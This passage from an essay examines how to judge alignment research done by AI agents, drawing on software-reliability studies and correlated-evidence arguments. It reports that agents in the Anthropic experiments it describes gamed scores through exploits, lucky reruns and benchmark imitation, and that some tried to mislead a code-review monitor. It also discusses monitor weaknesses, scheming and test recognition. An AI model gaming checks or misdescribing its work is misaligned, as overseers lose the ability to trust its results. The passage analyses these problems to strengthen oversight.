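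Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system, the expected time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.7, while total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

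An evaluator who wants more confidence than tests can provide has to bring it from somewhere else. The next example has invented numbers. Before any tests, there is a 50% chance that a program is faultless, and if it isn't, it fails once in every 1,000 uses. A faulty program would pass 1,000 independent tests with a probability of 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the program is faultless is therefore

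0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 73%.

The table changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Chance of being faultless before the tests | Failure rate if faulty | Clean tests | Chance of being faultless after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 73% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 96% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

More tests help a great deal with frequent failures, but 1,000 tests are almost useless for rare ones, where nearly all the confidence has to come from what the evaluator knew beforehand. A flaw in alignment research that matters only in an unusual situation, or only in a more capable model, is like the fault in the last row.

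In software, that prior knowledge usually comes from the process, such as the developer's record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that this evidence is also limited. If a method has produced a good enough system in all *n* of its previous uses, and the evaluator began with no view of the method's reliability, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%.

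Even this assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and there is no good measure of similarity. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that passes the pilot's commands to the wings electronically. An evaluator has the same difficulty deciding whether ten good experiments on small models are similar to one on a much larger model.

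Combining the two kinds of evidence helps modestly. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, adding 1,000 clean tests raises a starting figure of 92% to about 97%.

### When a second line of evidence adds little

Safety engineers often support a claim with two arguments, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much this helps in a simplified case. The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 times it has to act. One argument comes from testing and the other from *verification*, a logical check that the program does what its written specification requires.

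Verification proves little if the specification is wrong, and tests prove little if the *oracle*, which decides whether each test result is correct, misses failures. These flaws can share a cause, because people who misunderstood what the system should do may write both a bad specification and a bad oracle.

In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If the two were independent, both would be wrong 4% of the time, but here both are wrong 10% of the time. The probability that the safety claim is false is 12% after successful verification alone, 7.4% after clean tests alone, and 6.2% after both. Multiplying 12% by 7.4% would give 0.9%, which is far too low.

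The second argument helped much more in another example, where each argument alone left a doubt of 12% and the two together left 4.5%. In that example, the specification and the oracle were less likely to both be wrong than if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Wright also assumed that verification was more reliable, so the improvement wasn't due only to the weaker link between the two arguments.

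They also found cases in which good news reduces confidence. In one, 10,006 clean tests had made the claim 99.96% likely, but the probability fell to 96.7% when the program also passed verification. This happened because they assumed that any program would pass if the specification was wrong, while almost none except perfect programs would pass if it was correct. Only about 1% of programs built to a correct specification were perfect, so a pass was more than 100 times as likely if the specification was wrong. The pass raised the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%.

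Clean tests can also lower trust in the oracle. In another case, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the oracle was by then fairly likely to be missing failures. A laboratory might similarly trust an AI auditor less if it usually found several problems in a project and suddenly found none.

Littlewood and Wright don't say whether such reversals happen in real assessments, and they call some of the beliefs in their examples unlikely. They also prove that clean tests can't reduce confidence that a program is completely faultless, since a faultless program passes every test. The 50% in the earlier example could therefore only go up, but doubt about the oracle limits the increase. If there is a separate 10% chance that the oracle never reports a failure, 1,000 clean tests raise the 50% to 70% instead of 73%, and no number of tests can raise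 it above 91%.

### Following the rules and being safe

Because nobody can test software for a billion hours, regulators have often relied on rules about how developers should write it. The guidelines for civil aircraft that Littlewood and Strigini quote describe good practice and the documents that developers should keep. They don't set a numerical limit for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate the number with enough confidence.

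Littlewood and Strigini object that a developer can follow all of these practices without showing that the product is safe enough. Following them would be better evidence of safety if somebody had measured how often they lead to very reliable software, but there was little such data for most methods. *Design for Validation*, a paper on building systems whose reliability people can check, gives the example of the Airbus A320. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the aircraft, but the authority's head of avionics acknowledged that it couldn't fully verify the software.

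Good practice may still produce safe software, and some complex products, such as telephone exchanges, have had excellent records. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if developers reached the required level, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time. In their later *Software Reliability and Dependability*, they call for "some rigour" in using evidence about the process.

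One response is to ask developers for a safety case about the particular product instead of proof that they followed the rules. Britain's Ministry of Defence moved towards this approach when buying software. A safety case makes the argument easier to examine, but the evidence is still incomplete. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of such cases because some uncertainty is inevitable.

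Engineers can also design systems to depend less on software. Under British nuclear guidance, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 times it had to act, however good the evidence looked. If a plant needed to be safer than that, it had to have separate protection. An AI developer could similarly limit its confidence in any single piece of automated research and require other safeguards to cover the remaining risk.

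### What doesn't carry over to AI researchers

All these institutions benefit from many people with different backgrounds. Even if two NeurIPS committees are both unreliable, one can catch a wrong proof that the other missed. Engineers have tried to get the same benefit by having separate teams write different versions of a program. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence that this makes systems more reliable, but no agreement on how much.

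Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails 1% of the time overall. If their failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would both fail 0.01% of the time. Instead, they would both fail 0.1% of the time, ten times as often, even if the teams never communicated. Copies of a single AI model have much more in common than two teams of programmers, because they share all their training. Models from different companies should be more varied, but they have still learned from much of the same text.

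Human researchers also have reputations to protect. A scientist who fakes a result risks losing colleagues' trust for decades, which gives others some reason to believe work they haven't checked. An AI model may do research for only a few months before its developer replaces it. Its successor may behave differently, so the older model's good record is weaker evidence about the new one, for the same reason that Littlewood and Strigini doubt comparisons between software projects. A reputation also deters misconduct only if the model cares about it, which nobody can take for granted.

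The threat of punishment has a similar weakness. An employee who falsifies a safety test may lose a job or go to prison, and most people want to avoid both. A developer can retrain or shut down an AI, but the developer may not know whether the AI wants to avoid this. If it does, the threat gives it a reason to behave well where it expects to be caught and to hide its misconduct elsewhere. Outsiders can instead hold the company that runs the AI to account, because the company has a reputation to lose and can face legal penalties. But the company usually controls the evidence about how the research was done and may be in a hurry to use the results.

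## Two automated alignment experiments that used both

In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents did alignment research largely on their own. Both studies gave the agents numerically scored problems, so most of their evidence is about the agents' output. But some agents found ways to score well without doing the intended work, so the researchers needed other evidence to decide which scores were valid.

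### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a strong model (the student) using only labels from a weak model (the teacher). The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and both had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score for each method was its performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the teacher and a fully supervised student that the method closed.

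Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and shared findings and code with the others. The sandboxes contained no correct labels. An agent sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR.

Two of the authors had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents started with the authors' code and could invent new methods, while the authors only tuned existing ones. The agents also worked many more hours, since two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours.

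In early trials, the agents did worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, even though an evaluator might find that sequence easier to audit and take it as a sign of careful work. When they could choose their own steps, the agents tried a small experiment first and ran a full one only if the small one supported the idea.

Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. One method kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted which examples the strong model treated as similar. Wen and colleagues call this method "alien", but a person can follow each step. They expect agents' methods to become harder to understand if developers reward only results, and suggest training agents to make their work easier to understand.

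### Shortcuts that passed the tests

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the data. Anthropic reports that one agent, working on math problems, noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to find the answers. Others repeated the training with different random settings and kept the luckiest result, or used the scoring server to work out some of the test labels.

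The authors hadn't predicted any of these shortcuts, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Researchers usually look for shortcuts by testing a method on data from a different source, where a method that has learned a quirk of one dataset should do badly. But in mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test data from other sources, presumably because the same patterns held there. Someone therefore had to look at what the method did to find out whether the student had learned from its teacher, because a high score on unfamiliar data didn't show that.

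Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. For the main search, Wen and colleagues used the chat data, which was harder to exploit. Even there, they acknowledge that unlimited submissions made the test data more like validation data. The 0.97 is the best of many attempts, so the same method would probably do somewhat worse on fresh examples.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Tests on new tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods from the chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

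Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second method's heavy reliance on what the strong model could already do without training, which was much less for coding than for mathematics. Someone might have predicted this by reading the method closely, but not from its chat score alone. Reading a method this way is also a form of judging output.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's systems for training commercial models. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues report that this method had a PGR of 0.78, well below the best, so the trial doesn't show whether the best method would work at that scale. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the result as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's own summary calls the tested method the most effective one.

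It may not even be a fair test of the method they did try. The method works only if the strong model clearly prefers one of two answers, and Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak when the researchers asked it to reply with a single letter. They suspect a better way of asking would have helped. Still, they think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, so a method carries over only if the new setting has the same features.

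### Ten failures and several tests for each

The August study was harder to game because agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small open models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and compliance with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Five agents worked on each kind of failure for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

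The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed, much like the PGR. They took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 50% on each. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 60% compared with 50%, but its geometric mean is 0%, while the second method's is 50%.

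In an extra experiment, a team of agents worked on *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, but had only one benchmark to improve. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%.

For each failure, the main study also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, which tested for the same kind of failure in a different setting. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents conversations meant to provoke a failure and a second AI rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10.

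Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and did better than the original model in almost every Petri comparison. The Petri results are the cleanest evidence, because the researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which methods to test further but didn't use Petri to choose anything.

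The Petri audits also showed that the methods with the highest benchmark scores did little or no better than middling ones. In the audit for deception, where lower is better, the original model scored 7.5, the winning method 5.7, and a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4. For prompt injection, the original model scored 8.7, the winner 2.1, and a middling method 2.5. One deception method near the bottom of the ranking had improved on every benchmark but scored 8.1 in the audit, worse than the original model. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they treat the pattern as an open question.

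### Side effects that a safety score hides

A model can look safer because it has become less useful, so the August study rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check could catch a collapse in ability, but it could miss quite large losses because the samples were too small to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the later version of the paper, reports that instruction-following still fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

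In further runs, twelve agents at a time spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in larger models, scored by Petri audits. Here the researchers also rejected models that had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed this check, so the researchers would have chosen a model that refused too much if they had used only the safety score. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6, and every submission that scored between the two also refused too much.

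In the experiment closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72%. But the agent had been trying to improve scores on this same kind of audit, so Petri was no longer the held-out test it had been in the main study. The audit also covered only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't extend to alignment overall.

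### The checks on how the agents worked

In the August study, an agent had to write a short paper about each method before training the model. The paper explained the method and why it should work, but contained no results. The system then froze the text, so the agent couldn't revise its explanation after seeing the score. This resembles a registered report, except that an agent could write another paper and try again as often as time allowed.

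An AI monitor then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, or that took training data from the agent itself or from a more capable model. A second monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two didn't match, or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. If the agent changed the code after approval, it had to apply again.

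The held-out data sat in a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. After each run, another monitor checked the full record of each attempt, including the chain of thought, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything the monitor flagged.

The table sorts the main safeguards by the kind of evidence they provide, treating the trained model and its score as the output.

| Safeguard | Study | Evidence | What it helps to find out |
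|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the main benchmarks | Both | Output | Whether the method improves the chosen measure |
| New datasets or a held-out benchmark | Both | Output | Whether the gain depends on one set of questions |
| Trial on a larger model | Both | Output | Whether the method works at another scale |
| Petri audit | August | Output | Whether behaviour improves in new conversations |
| Checks on ability and refusals | August | Output | Whether the model became less useful |
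| Test answers kept from the agents | Both | Process | Whether an agent could have copied them |
| Paper frozen before results | August | Process | Whether the explanation came before the score |
| Code review before training | August | Process | Whether the method used forbidden data |
| Scan of the full record | August | Process | Whether the agent tried to cheat |

Code review could count as judging either the process or the output, because the code is part of the process that produced a score, but it is the output for someone who wants to use the training method on another model.

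Keeping the test answers away from the agents also makes the output evidence more reliable. A high score on a held-out benchmark suggests a real change in the model only if the agent couldn't have trained the model on the questions. The score doesn't show whether the agent could have done so, so the evaluator has to know how the laboratory stored the data.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

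Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. The research team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. The scoring rule may partly explain this, since an idea that fixed two benchmarks and left a third unchanged would get zero, and its author couldn't find out and revise it.

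The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with independent random errors and a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

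In another test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same survey of published research, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

### The cheating, and what the scores would have missed

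The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fit more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported.

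The 39 attempts are only those the monitor caught, so the true number may be higher. The monitor's final reviewer was the same model as the agents and might share their blind spots. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a later study of reward hacking by research agents, cites evidence that tests of such monitors may overstate how well they work, because the tests use fairly short records and few kinds of cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that optimized harder for its score might select lucky runs more carefully or tamper with the scoring.

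A lucky rerun looks like an improved method in a list of scores. The record of the agent's work shows that nothing had changed between runs, and it sometimes shows why the agent tried again. One agent described the rerun as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer had even less effect on the results, since none reached the top three. Anyone who only wants the best training method could ignore them. But they matter when deciding whether to trust the same agents with research that has no score, because they show that an agent will sometimes misdescribe its work to get it approved.

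Scores alone would have been more misleading in the April study, where some shortcuts scored well even on unfamiliar data. But checking only the process would have missed the method that failed on coding and the models that refused harmless requests.

The benefit of code review in the August study is harder to judge. The monitor stopped forbidden methods before anyone trained or scored them, so nobody knows whether one of them would have come first. Chen and colleagues removed other parts of their system, such as the forum where agents shared results, to test how much they mattered, but they didn't report a comparison without the monitor.

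### Problems chosen because they had scores

Anthropic says it deliberately chose an unusually suitable problem for the April study, because weak-to-strong training, unlike most alignment problems, has a single objective measure of success. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Neither study shows how to judge work that is hard to supervise.

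The early version of the August paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version drops this phrase and refers to evaluations specified in advance, and its new title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The change is an improvement because fallible people had already decided what the benchmarks should measure. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the questions provoked the intended behaviour.

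Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too rare in earlier models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so measuring them hundreds of times would take too long. Chen and colleagues suggest training models on the histories of earlier systems to predict which failures a new one will have. They also suggest having AIs turn a few examples of a new failure into a test.

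Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong research could eventually help with work that can't be scored. If agents found a method that worked well across many subjects, developers could use it to train AIs to judge less clearly defined research. The best method so far recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, and the researchers could measure that difference only because both subjects had correct answers.

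## From many results to one judgement of safety

Anthropic's two experiments produced rankings of training methods, but a developer deciding whether to use a new model needs a single judgement about that model. This judgement draws on many results about the model's training, its behaviour in tests and its internal workings. Bowkis and colleagues call it an *overall safety assessment* and define it as an estimate of the probability that the next AI system isn't scheming, given all the evidence.

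The estimate has to be well calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 of the systems given a 99% chance of being safe are actually safe. It can take the form of a safety case, a risk report, or one person's opinion after reading the evidence.

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each AI system helps to assess its successor. If the assessment is good enough, the successor joins the workforce that assesses the next system. The assessment therefore also has to include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge the new system's research. Small risks add up along such a chain. If each system has a 95% chance of being safe given that its predecessor was, the chance that five in a row are safe is about 77%.

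At first, people would choose the research directions and put the assessment together themselves. Later, AIs would do more of both, and their assessments might drift towards concepts that people don't know. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at that stage to a funding body judging the results of its grants.

### How correct papers can lead to a wrong verdict

Reviewers may miss errors in individual papers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overall assessment can also be badly wrong even if every paper is right, because the papers' uncertainties are correlated.

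A paper is "right" here if it is correct up to its stated uncertainty. For example, it might accurately report that a detector found no sign of scheming and accurately estimate a 10% chance that the detector doesn't work on this model. If ten papers use the same detector, they share that 10% risk. An assessor who treats it as ten separate risks will be far too confident, even though no paper contains a mistake.

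Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the *persona selection model*, roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If that is the wrong way to understand the system, all ten may be misleading at once.

Shared AI systems are one source of correlation. Copies of a model have the same weights and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers are another, because they may share biases. Papers can also share methods, assumptions and ways of thinking about a problem, whoever wrote them.

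Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers' use of the same interpretability technique. Others don't show up when an assessor compares papers two at a time. Suppose that each of three papers has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that any two are both wrong 1% of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. The third paper could still be wrong every time the other two are. All three would then be wrong 1% of the time, ten times as often as if their errors were all independent.

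The links can also change suddenly. Many papers might reasonably ignore *gradient hacking*, in which a model manipulates its own training, because no existing model can do it. If the next system can, the conclusions of all those papers may fail together.

### Ten favourable papers

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Ten papers test a new system, and all ten results are favourable. Suppose that a safe system always gets a favourable result, and an unsafe one gets it a third of the time. A favourable result is then three times as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the ten results multiply the odds of safety by 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049. An assessor who started with even odds would be 99.998% sure the system was safe.

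Now suppose that all ten papers assume that the system can't tell when people are testing it, and that there is a 20% chance that this is false. If it is false, an unsafe system behaves well in every test, so each paper comes out favourable either way. The probability that an unsafe system gets ten favourable papers is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (1/3)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.20001.

A safe system is certain to get ten favourable papers, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.20001, or about 5 to 1. An assessor who starts at even odds should therefore be only 83% sure that the system is safe.

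| Favourable papers | Ratio if independent | Chance of safety | Ratio with the shared assumption | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 3 | 27 | 96% | 4.4 | 81% |
| 5 | 243 | 99.6% | 4.9 | 83% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.998% | 5.0 | 83% |

When the papers share the assumption, the ratio can't go above 5 to 1 however many papers there are, and the first three provide most of the benefit. Studying the assumption would be much more useful than adding papers. If further work reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2%, the same ten papers would give a ratio of about 50 to 1, and the assessor could be 98% sure.

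The agreement among the papers is a reason to doubt the assumption. If the assumption is false, all ten results are certain to be favourable whether or not the system is safe, but if it is true, an unsafe system would almost certainly have failed at least one test. An assessor who started with even odds that the system is safe should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%.

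### When one AI wrote all the papers

The shared assumption can also be a judgement about the process. Suppose one AI wrote all ten papers, and reviewers accepted them because they believed this AI doesn't make mistakes they would miss. The reviewers have then relied on one judgement about the AI ten times. If that judgement is wrong, reading more of the AI's papers in the same way won't correct it, because those papers will look fine too.

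Evaluating the output can still help when it doesn't require trusting the AI, as with a fully checked proof. For other work, reviewers who have read a few papers would probably learn more by studying the AI than by reading more papers.

In the online discussion of the paper, one reader thinks Bowkis and colleagues worry too much about overconfidence. The reader expects people to give all AI-written research less weight, because they will know that some of it is bad but not which parts. In the reader's view, the main problem would be lost productivity, with millions of AI-written papers changing people's minds about as much as thousands of human-written ones would.

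People may well be this cautious, but giving each paper less weight isn't enough if they still treat the papers as independent. In the example, an assessor might count each paper as only 1.5 times as likely if the system is safe. Ten papers would still give a ratio of 58 to 1, when the correct figure is 5 to 1. With a ratio of just 1.1 for each paper, 100 papers would give nearly 14,000 to 1. An assessor has to limit the papers' combined weight, and needs some idea of what they share to set that limit.

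### Ways to deal with correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from safety engineering, where Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed using *Bayesian belief networks* to map how pieces of evidence are connected. In these diagrams, arrows link uncertain claims, and probabilities specify how each claim depends on others. In the example, an arrow would run from the shared assumption to each of the ten papers, and the calculation would give 5 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1.

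The network can include only the connections that somebody has thought of, and somebody has to supply the probabilities. A yes-or-no claim that depends directly on ten other yes-or-no claims needs 1,024 probabilities unless the assessor simplifies the problem. Littlewood and Wright's results show that the effects can be hard to predict even with two arguments, and an automated research programme might have thousands of papers.

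AI debate doesn't remove the difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so the conclusion follows if every step holds. A safety assessment instead requires combining probabilities, and people can judge each probability correctly and still combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AIs can combine probabilities correctly for sets of related events, which would at least show how often the AIs make mistakes.

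An assessment that depends on fewer papers has fewer connections to work out. An AI could choose the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also propose *compactification*, in which an AI regularly produces a few new studies meant to capture the findings of the whole body of research. A second AI sees only these studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The new studies score higher when its predictions are more accurate.

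People could check a few studies much more carefully than thousands. But the score measures how well the new studies represent the old conclusions, and those conclusions may be wrong. If every original paper assumes that the system can't recognise tests, new studies that make the same assumption could score very well. Compactification would help most if reviewers used the time it saved to question what the studies have in common.

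Developers could also use several different AI systems. A contributor quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* worries that a future version of Claude might, with low probability, become hostile to people and then win over all its other copies. The contributor thinks developers will need diverse models whose alignment problems are *de-correlated*, meaning the models don't tend to go wrong together.

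The same idea applies to research. Suppose two AIs each write five of the ten papers, and for each AI there is a 20% chance that something about it makes all its papers favourable whether or not the system is safe. If these failures are independent, the ratio rises from 5 to about 24, and the chance that the system is safe rises from 83% to 96%. If the chance that both AIs fail is 10% instead of 4%, the ratio is about 10 and the chance that the system is safe is 91%. Using different AIs therefore helps even when their failures are partly correlated, but it doesn't correct biases in the people who review both AIs' work.

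Outside replication has a similar limit. An independent team that writes its own code can discover that the original agent made a programming error or invented its data. But if the team repeats the test on a model that recognises tests, it will get the same misleading result. A different kind of experiment would be more informative, such as one that looks inside the model for signs that it recognises the test.

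Another participant in the online discussion has tried to make these checks easier by building an interface for research done by agents. It lists the assumptions and datasets that projects share, so that a fault in one dataset immediately casts doubt on every project that used it. Each result also comes with a script for reproducing it. So far the participant hasn't found a version that works better than their usual way of working with agents.

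Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing which remedies work by planting flaws, as Leike proposed for a single piece of work. One team would have an agent hide errors in a whole collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. The experiment wouldn't test for mistakes that the organisers share with both teams.

### Errors in the question

One critic in the discussion thinks badly framed questions are a bigger danger than undetected errors, and gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Before the crisis, analysts used a formula called the Gaussian copula to price bundles of loans. They estimated the correlation between defaults using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model fitted its data, but together the models were disastrously wrong once prices fell. The critic doubts that a better way of combining them would have helped, because nobody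 involved had an incentive to question the framing that determined which evidence they looked at.

The critic's other example is aircraft automation in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers had verified that autopilots met their specifications, yet some aircraft flew into the ground with their autopilots working as specified. Researchers from outside the engineering teams, who studied how people use machines, introduced ideas such as *mode confusion*, in which a pilot misunderstands what the autopilot is set to do. More tests against the specification wouldn't have revealed this problem.

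An automated research programme could make the same kind of mistake. For instance, its papers might all be about whether a single copy of a model is scheming, when the danger comes from how thousands of copies behave together. The assessment could then miss the danger even if every paper were correct.

This problem partly overlaps with the one Bowkis and colleagues describe, since they count shared ways of thinking among the sources of correlation. They also class steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise task. But the critic is right that better methods for combining evidence aren't enough, because an assessor can't add an arrow to a network for an assumption nobody has noticed. The financial example also suggests that the two problems can be hard to separate, since a narrow view of the housing market made the estimated correlations wrong.

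A reader who works on testing robots and other physical systems is more optimistic about part of the problem. Engineers in that field measure which kinds of situation their tests have covered and have methods for finding the kinds they missed. These methods could reveal, for example, that nobody had tested many copies of a model together. The reader accepts that they don't solve the problem of correlated evidence and can't prove that the list of situations is complete.

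### What OpenAI says it will require

OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases after agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

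The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review training data, and graders to be adjusted to penalise cheating. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, so that the chain of thought stays useful for monitoring. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which the work can't proceed.

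*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account by 卜, describes how OpenAI wants the safety case to be reviewed. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

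These requirements concern both the model and the argument that it is safe. The table treats each of them in turn as the output.

| Requirement | What people are judging | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model's behaviour | The model | Output |
| Checks on whether it recognises tests | The model | Output |
| Review of training data and graders | The model | Process |
| Keeping the chain of thought from graders | The model | Process |
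| Dissenting report on the argument | The safety case | Output |
| Auditors' access to check the argument | The safety case | Output |
| Leaders' personal responsibility for the case | The safety case | Process |

If the model later does alignment research, all the evidence about the model becomes process evidence about its research. The guidelines also require tamper-proof records of agents' activity, which help evaluators check how a model behaved and how a result was produced. Other requirements, such as stronger sandboxes, limit the harm a model can do but do not show whether it is aligned.

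IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as producing training data or grading other models, and remove the effects. Such a record would help an assessor see which results may share errors because they depend on the same model, but it wouldn't show which results depend on the same mistaken idea.

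OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification.

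Outside evaluators will test some of the claims. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it.
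- Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
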